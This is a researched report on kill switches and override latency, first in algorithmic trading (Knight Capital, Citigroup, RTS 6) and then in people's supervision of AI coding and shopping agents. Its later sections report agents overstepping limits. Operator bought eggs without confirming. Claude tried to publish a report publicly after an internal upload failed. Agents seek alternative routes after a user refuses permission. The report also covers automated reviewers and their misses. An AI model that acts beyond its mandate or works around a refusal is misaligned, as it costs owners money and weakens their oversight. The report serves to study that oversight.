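In algorithmic trading, software decides at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, recommends several layers of control over such software.

Limits apply first, before an order reaches the market. One limit rejects orders that are too large, another rejects orders priced too far from the current price, and a third restricts the total position a trader can build in a day. The position limit should include unfilled orders. If a trader may hold 10,000 shares, owns 8,000 and has an outstanding order for 1,500 more, the system should reject a new order for 1,000. The trader, the broker and the exchange can each set their own limits, so one party's limit may block an order that another's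 allows.

Once orders are in the market, staff watch positions and alerts. If the connection to the exchange fails, staff can't withdraw orders through it, so many exchanges offer to cancel a firm's orders automatically when they lose contact with its system. FIA wants this service to remain optional because cancelling can add risk. For example, if a firm has bought shares and placed an order to sell futures against them, cancelling that order would leave the shares unhedged. The service also usually doesn't help a customer who loses the connection to a broker. That customer has to contact the broker and ask it to cancel the orders.

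A kill switch, the last layer of control, blocks new orders and usually cancels outstanding ones. FIA encourages firms to build one into their own software, for use by both the trader and the person responsible for risk. Brokers can cut off a customer, and exchanges provide switches for firms that connect to them directly. If a broker has stopped a trader through the exchange's switch, the trader should not be able to undo the stop.

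None of these controls reverses a completed trade. After using a kill switch, the firm still owns whatever its software bought and may have to sell it at a loss.

### How one exchange's switch works

Cboe's *Kill Switch Control* describes the switch on the Cboe Futures Exchange, an American derivatives market. A trading firm or the clearing firm that guarantees its trades can activate the switch through a web page or by sending a command from its own software.

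The switch applies to one firm identifier and covers futures, options or both. When a firm activates it, the exchange rejects every new order and quote that carries the identifier. Cancelling orders already in the market is optional, so a firm that leaves them there may keep trading for a while as others accept them. A firm with several identifiers would presumably need to stop each one.

Restarting is deliberately harder than stopping, because the firm has to contact the exchange's trade desk. But the block also ends when the exchange restarts its system for the next trading segment, whether or not anyone has repaired the faulty software. The switch works more like a pause than a revocation, so to stop for longer, the firm must activate it again or disconnect the software.

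### What the law requires

The main European rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018. Article 12 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the markets where it trades. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. This information lets it stop a single malfunctioning algorithm without stopping everything else.

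In *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains that a firm with several trading systems can combine switches and procedures instead of using a single kill switch, as long as one decision can lead to the immediate withdrawal of all its orders or any subset of them.

RTS 6 requires monitoring systems to produce an alert within five seconds of the relevant event, but the firm only has to act on it "as soon as possible". The European Commission also requires firms to have a policy on using the kill switch and a way to shut down algorithms without disrupting the market. Firms must test these arrangements every year.

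ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) adds that a firm using someone else's algorithm should be able to suspend or end the algorithm's trading without the supplier's consent. A shopper whose agent pays with Stripe's tokens has no equivalent power, because only the agent's business can revoke them. The briefing also treats trading as algorithmic if software chose the price or quantity, so a firm cannot avoid the rules by having a trader approve orders before they go out.

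Britain kept RTS 6 when it left the EU, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2025) amended it with effect from 23 October 2025.

In the United States, the Market Access Rule focuses on preventing bad orders. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), brokers with direct market access must have controls reasonably designed to stop erroneous or duplicate orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. They must also review the controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify compliance every year. The rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost control of its trading software on 1 August 2012.

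### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The fault began with code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A function called Power Peg had once done this job, with a counter that stopped it when the customer's order was complete. Knight retired Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere and did not check whether Power Peg still worked.

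In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require a colleague to check the work. On that server, the signal would still start Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should.

| New York time | What happened | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
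| From 8:01 | An internal system began sending e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", 97 of them before the market opened | Nobody acted on them |
| 9:30 | The market opened, and the eighth server began sending orders without end | Senior staff saw a large position building up |
| Between 9:30 and about 10:15 | The router kept trading | Technology staff looked for the fault and removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg there too |
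| About 10:15 | Knight stopped sending the orders | – |

The SEC does not give the time of the failed repair, so it is unclear how much of the damage came before it. By the end, the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others, and it eventually lost more than $460 million.

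Knight's staff noticed the problem quickly, but several things kept them from stopping it. The account where the unwanted trades collected also received trades from other sources, so staff could not easily tell where the position came from. Their monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy, and it showed positions without the limits. Knight also had no procedure that told its technology staff when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it was still trading.

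The e-mails were a missed opportunity. At 8:01 the mistake had not yet cost anything, and Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the server. But Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, so it would be harsh to say they ignored warnings.

### Loss per minute times latency

The money at stake in a delayed stop is roughly:

loss = loss per minute × override latency in minutes

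Knight's $460 million loss over 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute. If the loss had built up evenly, a stop at 9:35 would have limited it to about $51 million. It probably didn't build up evenly. The failed repair spread the fault to more servers, so later minutes may have been more expensive, and part of the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight could sell the shares.

The calculation also works in reverse, to show how quickly someone has to act:

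longest acceptable latency = largest acceptable loss / loss per minute

If Knight could have tolerated a loss of $1 million, it had about six seconds to stop the router. No person could have noticed the fault, understood it and acted in that time. If a shopping agent wastes $20 an hour and its owner can tolerate a loss of $100, the owner has five hours to stop it. A human stop may therefore be adequate for the shopper but far too slow for the broker, even if both have equally good controls and are equally attentive.

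Knight had a position limit that could have triggered a stop in time, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The limit for the account that collected the trades was $2 million, counting purchases and sales together. The account ended up with about $6.65 billion, so at an even pace it would have passed the limit in less than a second. Knight already used automatic controls elsewhere in the firm, where some strategies shut down when they reached preset limits on profit and loss.

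Some automatic limits would not have helped. The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a limit on order size would probably have let nearly all the orders through. Knight's price limit did not apply to the 212 orders, because customers had sent them before the market opened, for the opening auction. According to the SEC, Knight needed a check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and a firm-wide limit that blocked further orders.

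### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the dollar value. The system created a basket of orders worth $444 billion.

The screen made the mistake hard to see. The trader checked a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the price of the index. The price feed was unavailable, so the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which differed only in sign from the 58 million the trader expected to see.

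At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some concerned hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest concerned soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss. The trader dismissed all the warnings without reading to the end. A final box then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

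The table follows the basket through Citigroup's controls.

| Control | Result | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on single orders | Cancelled 58 orders | $248 billion |
| Soft warnings | The trader dismissed them | None |
| Final confirmation | The trader clicked "OK" | None |
| Entry checks in the trading system | Rejected seven orders because of missing data and closed markets | $7 billion |
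| Automatic suspension during trading | Suspended 242 orders | $163 billion |
| Staff monitoring alerts | Did not pass them on | None |
| Cancellation by the trader | Ended everything that was left | Most of the remaining $26 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake and lost $48 million. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares had fallen just over 4% from its previous close.

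The trader found the error by accident. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the trader opened a risk screen at 09:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded a client's trade. The screen should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose. Instead it showed a rapidly growing position of $800 million that would gain if they fell. The trader went back to the order and cancelled it at 09:10:30, after several attempts.

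The orders had begun trading at 08:56:40, so the override latency was just under 14 minutes. It took about ten of those minutes to notice the problem and another three and a half to decide and cancel. At Knight, staff noticed almost immediately and then spent most of the 45 minutes trying to work out what to do.

Citigroup's losses averaged about $3.5 million a minute. If they accrued evenly, cancelling immediately at 09:07 would have saved about $12 million. Better monitoring could have saved more, because the trading system had produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders by 08:56:46. If someone had telephoned the trader at 08:58 and the trader had taken the same three and a half minutes to cancel, the sales would have ended nine minutes earlier, saving about $31 million.

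Citigroup employed people to make that decision. The staff who normally watched these alerts were on leave, and the desk covering for them did not pass the alerts on. Staff on the covering desk saw the market falling, then rang other desks and searched the news to find out why, without realising that their own firm was selling. A separate monitoring team's software had filtered out nearly all the alerts. That team e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later because nobody had replied.

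The slow pace of trading also helped. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the rest of the day, so when the trader cancelled, it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion in orders it had received. A firm can reduce its exposure by slowing its software as well as by stopping it sooner. A household could do the same by giving its agent a weekly allowance instead of a yearly one.

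### What firms must record and report

The two regulators' notices let us measure latency unusually precisely, but only because the error was serious enough to investigate. If a trader stops a faulty algorithm after ten seconds and loses $4,000, the public will probably never hear about it. The known cases therefore overrepresent late stops and are weak evidence of how quickly firms usually act.

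RTS 6 requires firms to keep many of the records that a fuller study would need. High-frequency trading firms must record the details of every order immediately and keep them for five years. Brokers that let clients send orders directly to a market must record those orders, including changes and cancellations, and the alerts from their monitoring systems. All firms must record who made and who approved each material change to their trading software.

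No article of RTS 6 requires a firm to report its use of a kill switch to the regulator or the public. A firm must, however, promptly report a serious breach of computer security to the regulator, explaining what happened and what it did in response. Other rules may still require a firm to tell its regulator about a serious trading error.

An investigator could look for kill switch use in the order records by finding moments when a firm cancelled all its orders at once. This would produce many false matches, since a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell may withdraw all its prices before an important economic announcement. The records also do not show when a person first noticed a problem, so the investigator could not tell how much of the delay before a stop came from inattention and how much from hesitation.

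Regulators' reviews have focused on whether firms have suitable controls. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten trading firms it examined had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, although some had not made clear who was responsible for those controls. The published findings do not include how often the firms used a kill switch. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA asked two of the firms for formal assurances that they would make progress, and by September 2025 it had sent no further data requests as part of this work.

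ESMA reports that a larger European exercise in 2024, with a similar focus, found that most firms had built limits into their trading, but that practices differed and were not always robust. Such findings show how widely firms have adopted controls, but not whether staff would use a kill switch in time. That matters in the Citigroup case, because the firm had both a monitoring desk and a way to cancel.

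### Unneeded, or used too late?

FIA calls the kill switch a last resort and suggests that it may be "redundant" where the trader, broker and exchange all have adequate limits. If firms rarely use the switch, adequate limits would be the benign explanation. The Citigroup case gives this explanation some support, since automatic controls blocked most of the basket before anyone realised something was wrong.

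Alternatively, people may hesitate because stopping is expensive. A trading firm earns nothing while its software is off and may be left with half-finished trades. In another Citigroup incident, in May 2018, a client wanted to move shares from a competitor, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number of shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff saw the rejected purchase and resent part of it, but did not see the rejected sale until after the closing auction. The PRA reports that Citigroup bought 2 million shares with no matching sale and lost $2.7 million. A kill switch used halfway through a pair of trades could leave a firm exposed in the same way.

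Whether staff should wait to confirm a fault before shutting a system down depends on the loss per minute. Suppose that a shutdown costs $500,000 in missed business and that checking for a fault takes five minutes. If a faulty system loses $10 million a minute, waiting could cost $50 million, so staff should stop it immediately if they think there is more than about a 1% chance of a fault. If it loses $10,000 a minute, waiting could cost only $50,000, so they should stop it immediately only if they are about 91% sure it is faulty.

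Hesitating can be reasonable when losses build slowly and disastrous when they build fast, but staff may not know which they are facing. At Knight, the monitoring screen became inaccurate because the faulty software was trading so much. An employee who wrongly stops the system will also have to explain the lost business, while one who spends five minutes investigating may look prudent. A firm can reduce this problem by deciding in advance when staff must disconnect the system, which Knight had not done.

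Both explanations are probably partly true. Good limits should reduce the number of emergencies, and people may still respond badly to the few that remain. As with any override rate, a count of kill-switch activations could not separate the two explanations without a count of the emergencies.

### When an automatic stop counts as human control

If only software can act within six seconds, people can control such a system mainly by deciding beforehand when it must stop. Such an automatic limit can meet both the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control, but it can later fail them even if no one changes it.

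One of Citigroup's limits suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices unusually volatile. Nobody reviewed the change over the next two years, and on the day of the error the limit suspended only eight orders. The FCA concluded that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the sales. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold four days after the error.

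Other limits did not suit the traders' work. The hard block on a single order was set at $2 billion, although the trader had intended to sell only $58 million across hundreds of shares. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the value of a whole basket since 2013, most recently $4 billion. The London desk had no such limit, and the FCA found that one would have prevented the incident.

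People can also weaken a limit by changing it too freely. The PRA found that traders on another part of Citigroup's equities business changed a limit on order values 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the firm's policy required. A researcher who counted every human change to a setting as evidence of control would misread these changes, because the traders were bypassing the people who were supposed to control them.

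European rules restrict who can overrule an automatic stop. RTS 6 lets a firm send an order its limits have blocked, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk department must check the order, and a designated person must authorise it. ESMA adds that a trader should not be able to get round a hard block by splitting a large order into small ones. An AI agent with a limit on each purchase could split purchases in the same way, so its owner should also limit its total spending.

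Soft warnings leave the decision with the trader, and a trader who has seen thousands of them may stop reading them. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks among the 711 warnings, so the Citigroup trader overrode 646 soft ones with a single click. Judged only by the number of warnings, this was one of the most heavily supervised orders of the day. ESMA now recommends that dismissing a warning take some effort, such as retyping the order's details. That might have helped the Citigroup trader notice they had used the wrong box, although people can also learn to retype numbers without thinking.

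RTS 6 has a better rule for software that repeats the same strategy. After a preset number of repetitions, the system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. The urgent step, stopping, is automatic, and only the restart, which can wait, needs a person. If nobody is watching, the trading stops, whereas at Knight it continued until someone intervened.

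Automatic limits still cover only the dangers someone has thought of. Ten months before its collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate real prices. Knight fixed that system but, according to the SEC, did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. A firm that relies on automatic stops therefore needs people to study its errors and near misses and adjust the limits.

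## How people supervise AI agents that act and spend

Citigroup employed a desk of people to watch its trading software. The owner of an AI agent is often the only person watching it, and can refuse its requests for permission or interrupt its work. Most of the evidence on how owners supervise agents comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer. These agents can delete files or leak secrets but rarely buy anything, so the evidence is more useful for understanding how people supervise agents in general than how they supervise spending.

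### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's February 2026 study measured how customers supervised Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked permission by default before running a command or changing a file, but users could turn on auto-approve to let it act without asking. The study counted interruptions per turn. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

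| Measure | From | To | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (750 sessions) | Customers who joined after 19 September 2025 |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% (experienced users) | The same customers |
| Human interventions per session | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) | Anthropic's own staff |

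The three rows can all be true, although the first and third seem to show people supervising less and the second seems to show them supervising more. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she turns on auto-approve, interrupting is the main way she can still stop Claude mid-task. Some of the experienced users' interruptions therefore replace refusals, which the interruption rate does not include.

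The staff figure uses a different unit. If a session has 100 short turns and the user interrupts 5% of them, she intervenes five times. If Claude later does the same work in 40 longer turns and she interrupts 9% of them, she intervenes 3.6 times, so her rate per turn nearly doubles while her interventions per session fall.

Claude also needed less correction. Its success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. These figures can't show whether the staff would have intervened more if Claude had got worse.

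Longer turns could produce much of the rise in interruptions that Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. If users stop 1% of individual actions, they will interrupt about 4.9% of turns with five actions and 9.6% of turns with ten, without watching any more closely. The most experienced users are also unusual. Anyone who joined after 19 September and reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five sessions a day, including weekends.

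Users often had little time to intervene. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so someone who stepped away for a few minutes could miss several. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January.

### What the interruptions were for

Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent cause. These were the most common.

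| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Only the first category clearly includes corrections, and it also includes cases where users added a fact that Claude lacked. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they corrected Claude or gave it missing context in about 3% of turns (32% of 9%). In another 19% of interruptions, users had what they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds, none of which implies that Claude had made a mistake.

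So a company that counted every interruption as a caught error would exaggerate its users' vigilance, probably by a factor of three or more, and a critic who counted them all as software failures would exaggerate the failures just as much. Some of these interruptions hardly count as overrides, because the user stopped the agent only once she had what she wanted.

### A million actions by other companies' agents

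Other companies build agents that use Anthropic's models through its API, an interface that lets one program use another. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from this traffic, each a single action such as running code or sending an email.

According to Claude's classification, 73% of the calls had a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound because, when Anthropic's researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that Claude sometimes detected a person who wasn't there but was nearly always right that nobody was involved. At least a quarter of the calls therefore seem to have had no human involvement that Anthropic could observe, although some customers may have reviewed the results later. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, where errors may be harder for a person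 to spot.

In one cluster of calls, agents traded cryptocurrency for profit on their own. The cluster averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk on scales from 1 to 10. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated. The low average risk score doesn't rule out a few ruinous trades among many small ones.

These data cannot show how often people override agents' spending. Anthropic cannot reliably link API requests into sessions, so if an owner shut down a trading agent, the requests would stop just as they would if the agent had finished its work. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, while finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent. The sample also gives busy agents more weight, so an agent that makes 2,000 edits to a program counts 2,000 times as much as one that places a single order. All of the traffic went to one provider's models,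 which may attract different users from its rivals' models.

### An outside check on Anthropic's figures

Stanford researchers have built an independent dataset of coding-agent sessions that developers agreed to publish. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code, and the researchers used only those sessions to compare their results with Anthropic's.

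Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. They also objected after about 46% of turns by correcting Claude, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Counting only interruptions would have missed roughly nine in ten of the times users pushed back. The users were developers who had volunteered to publish their work, so they may be more careful than most.

The two studies disagree about whether Claude asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found that Claude Code did, and it regards these pauses as an important kind of oversight. In the Stanford data, Claude asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. The difference may be due to the work each group of users gave Claude, but the benign reading should not rely heavily on agents knowing when to ask.

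Baumann and colleagues also measured security weaknesses that users missed. They called a session "vibe coding" if the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer saved to the project. A scanning program flagged 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in these sessions, compared with 0.15 where the person and the agent wrote the code together. Users pushed back about equally often in both kinds of session, so they were still supervising, but they didn't catch more weaknesses where there were more to catch. People don't notice a security weakness unless they look for it, and the same is true of a 3% overcharge.

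Vibe coders kept 65% of the lines the agent wrote, while developers who shared the coding with it kept 56%. Baumann and colleagues note that vibe coders could have kept more because the code was better or because they scrutinized it less.

### Approving without reading

A permission prompt requires the owner to make a decision, but she can approve it without thinking. After enough prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

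Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, but users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting a task. People seem to think carefully when asked what the agent should achieve, but approve each step with little scrutiny. Some rejected plans were probably reasonable and the user wanted to refine them, so the 39% does not measure Claude's errors.

Many users also avoid permission prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of command-line users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a very small study in which 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. Participants granted narrower permissions 3.5 times as often when the software offered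 suitable limits. Some permissions that look reckless may therefore have been granted because the software offered no convenient way to limit them.

Tiredness only partly explains why people approve agents' actions without careful review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes repeated approvals partly to habit and pressure to deliver work, and warns against reading them as growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear, so even a user who read it carefully might not have known what they were approving. Some reports had both problems.

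Anthropic tested how often people approve something they should refuse. It paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is the closest thing to a measured catch rate for people supervising AI agents. It may understate the rate in real work, since the testers had none of their own files at stake. But they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual, though they didn't know what the study was measuring. The fall from 17% to 5% shows that the same kind of supervision can weaken within hours while the override rate hardly changes.

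### Letting software do the reviewing

Anthropic ran the study to compare people with auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. It blocks actions that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for, and the agent then looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

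Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic's published counts are enough to show where the two reviewers differed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a person and auto mode had both reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. On this evidence, a tired person adds almost nothing to the software, though a careful one might add more. Anthropic had earlier found that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude exceeded its instructions, and conceded that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

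In those cases, the reviewer usually recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The same mistake could also happen in shopping, since someone who asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon has not necessarily asked the agent to book it.

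Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the planted commands, because users chose their own mode and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, and says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

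In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Two months later it announced the same change for most of its other apps. The February figures on auto-approve therefore cover a choice that many users no longer have to make. A rise in sessions without manual approval will now partly reflect users who never changed the default.

OpenAI and the coding company Cursor have built similar reviewers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate OpenAI's version with 10,000 actions by its coding agent, Codex:

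- 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area of the computer and needed no approval;
- 713 of the other 720 went ahead after the automatic reviewer approved them;
- 4 of the 7 that it denied led the agent to a safer alternative;
- 3 reached the user.

With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 prompts. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that about 7% of Cursor conversations in the equivalent mode interrupt the user at least once. These figures measure how often the software asks for a person's input. Neither company reports how often people stop the software, so the figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's interruption rates.

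With automatic review, the total share of bad actions stopped can rise while the share that the owner stops falls almost to zero. Owners would then be safer but have less practice at intervening. People debating override rates tend to treat these two shares as one.

The owner's control then depends largely on who writes the reviewer's rules. Anthropic supplies a fixed template and more than 20 default rules, and lets users define which systems to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. An owner who sets these limits keeps more control than one who accepts the defaults without reading them.

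A refusal may also achieve less than the owner expects. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for alternative paths after a user denies permission. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked it. Similarly, if an owner rejects a $300 jacket from one shop, the agent might order it from another. To prevent this, she would need to say whether she objects to the shop, the price or the jacket.

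### Agents that buy things

There is far less evidence of what owners do when agents shop and make payments. The card networks have only recently opened to agents. Visa expanded its agent payments programme worldwide in late April 2026, and Mastercard and the bank Santander completed what they called Europe's first live agent payment in March, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*.

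Few people seem to use these systems without supervision yet. PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) reports that Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in September that the company was seeing adoption "for shopping, but not yet for autonomous payments". People were comparing products with AI and then going to the seller's website to pay. McInerney had a strong incentive to talk up the market, so his admission is more credible than most statements about it.

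Surveys give a much more favourable impression. In PSE Consulting research reported by The Green Sheet, 85% of British shoppers who planned to use AI for their holiday purchases said they would trust it to place orders and pay. That figure excludes everyone who had no plans to use AI. In a Visa survey, 61% of respondents said they would trust Visa to handle agents' transactions, a result Visa has a clear interest in publicising. Neither survey shows what people do when an agent has their card, or whether they check its purchases afterwards.

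Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, expects consumers to trust AI agents more as they use them, and doubts they will give agents unrestricted authority at the start (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time*, 2026). If he is right, a low revocation rate in the early years would mainly reflect how little authority consumers had granted.

No revocation rate for AI agents' spending mandates appears to be public. Visa, Mastercard and American Express do not seem to have published how many agent purchases their customers approve, decline, cap, dispute or return. Digital wallets, marketplaces and stablecoin services do not seem to have published such figures either, though some may exist. Even the number of purchases is uncertain, because retailers can see AI agents visiting their sites but cannot connect the visits to sales, according to PYMNTS's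 *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026).

American Express and Chargebacks911, which sells dispute management, make opposite predictions about disputes over agents' purchases, and neither has supported its forecast with a dispute rate. American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network. Fortune (2026) reports that its spokesperson argues disputes will fall because the company checks both the agent and the cardholder before any payment. Those checks should reduce fraud, but an authorised agent can still buy the wrong size. Chargebacks911 warns of a new category of disputes that the industry is not ready for.

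Some shopping agents don't hold a spending mandate. ChatGPT's agent asks for permission before it makes a purchase, and the user can take over the browser at any time, according to AARP. Its users are much like programmers answering permission prompts. They may do better than Anthropic's testers, because a price and a shop's name are easier to understand than a line of code. But somebody who approves 40 grocery items a week may soon stop reading the prompts too.

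### Two owners who found out too late

In February 2025 the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent that controlled a web browser, to find cheap eggs. He gave it his logins for grocery delivery services without considering that they also gave it access to the cards he had saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, where the minimum order was $20, and then switched to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase, according to his column in the AI Incident Database.

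OpenAI's Operator spent $31.43 to have a dozen eggs delivered to Fowler. OpenAI had designed it to ask for confirmation before any purchase and acknowledged that this safeguard had failed, according to the AI Incident Database. Fowler had never agreed to the purchase, so there was no mandate to revoke. He noticed it within minutes only because his card company sent a separate alert, which came too late for him to stop the order.

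Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, complains that Google's payment protocol can trace an agent's spending but does not help an owner who never approved the purchase. A good record would let Fowler prove what had happened, but he would still need someone to refund him.

The second owner, who lost much more, gave an AI agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account in May 2026 and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist computer network. The agent rented servers for the job. The owner shut the agent down after 24 hours and reported an AWS bill of $6,531.30, according to network engineer Lan Tian's account, *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*.

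The agent was only partly to blame for the bill. Members of the network noticed it and deliberately wasted its resources, and accounts differ on whether the owner had approved the servers. The owner is also the only source for the size of the bill. If the figures are right and the spending was steady, the agent cost about $272 an hour, so an owner willing to lose $100 had about 22 minutes to stop it.

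Even an attentive owner might have missed that deadline, because cloud billing alerts run about a day behind actual spending (InfoQ, 2026). Someone who relied on the alerts and acted on the first one immediately could still have lost around $6,500. The override latency would have been almost the same for a vigilant owner as for a careless one. To limit the loss, this owner would have had to watch the servers directly or give the agent an account that could not spend more than $100.

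## Measuring override frequency and latency at scale

The $6,531 cloud bill shows how one owner failed to stop an agent in time. Measuring how common such failures are requires comparable records from many owners, including the large majority who never stop anything. Several companies hold parts of such records.

### What to record about each purchase

The log should cover every action the software takes or proposes, because an intervention rate can't be calculated from interventions alone. The table shows the minimum the log should record for a hypothetical order of printer ink.

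| Item | Example | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate and owner | Mandate 4471, owner 82 | Agent provider, wallet |
| Limits and expiry | $60 an order, office supplies only, until 3 September | Agent provider, wallet |
| Action and amount | Two ink cartridges, $48 | Agent provider, merchant |
| Time of the action | 09:00:00 | Everyone involved |
| Alert sent and opened | 09:00:05 and 18:02:00 | Whoever sent the alert |
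| Who or what intervened | The owner, on the shop's website | Merchant |
| Time of the command | 18:10:00 | Merchant |
| Time it took effect | 18:10:20 | Merchant |
| Money recovered | $48 | Merchant, card issuer |

The override latency is about nine hours and ten minutes. Without the log of when the owner opened the alert, an analyst could not tell whether the owner was slow to notice it or slow to decide. But opening an alert is only a rough sign of noticing it, since people open messages without reading them.

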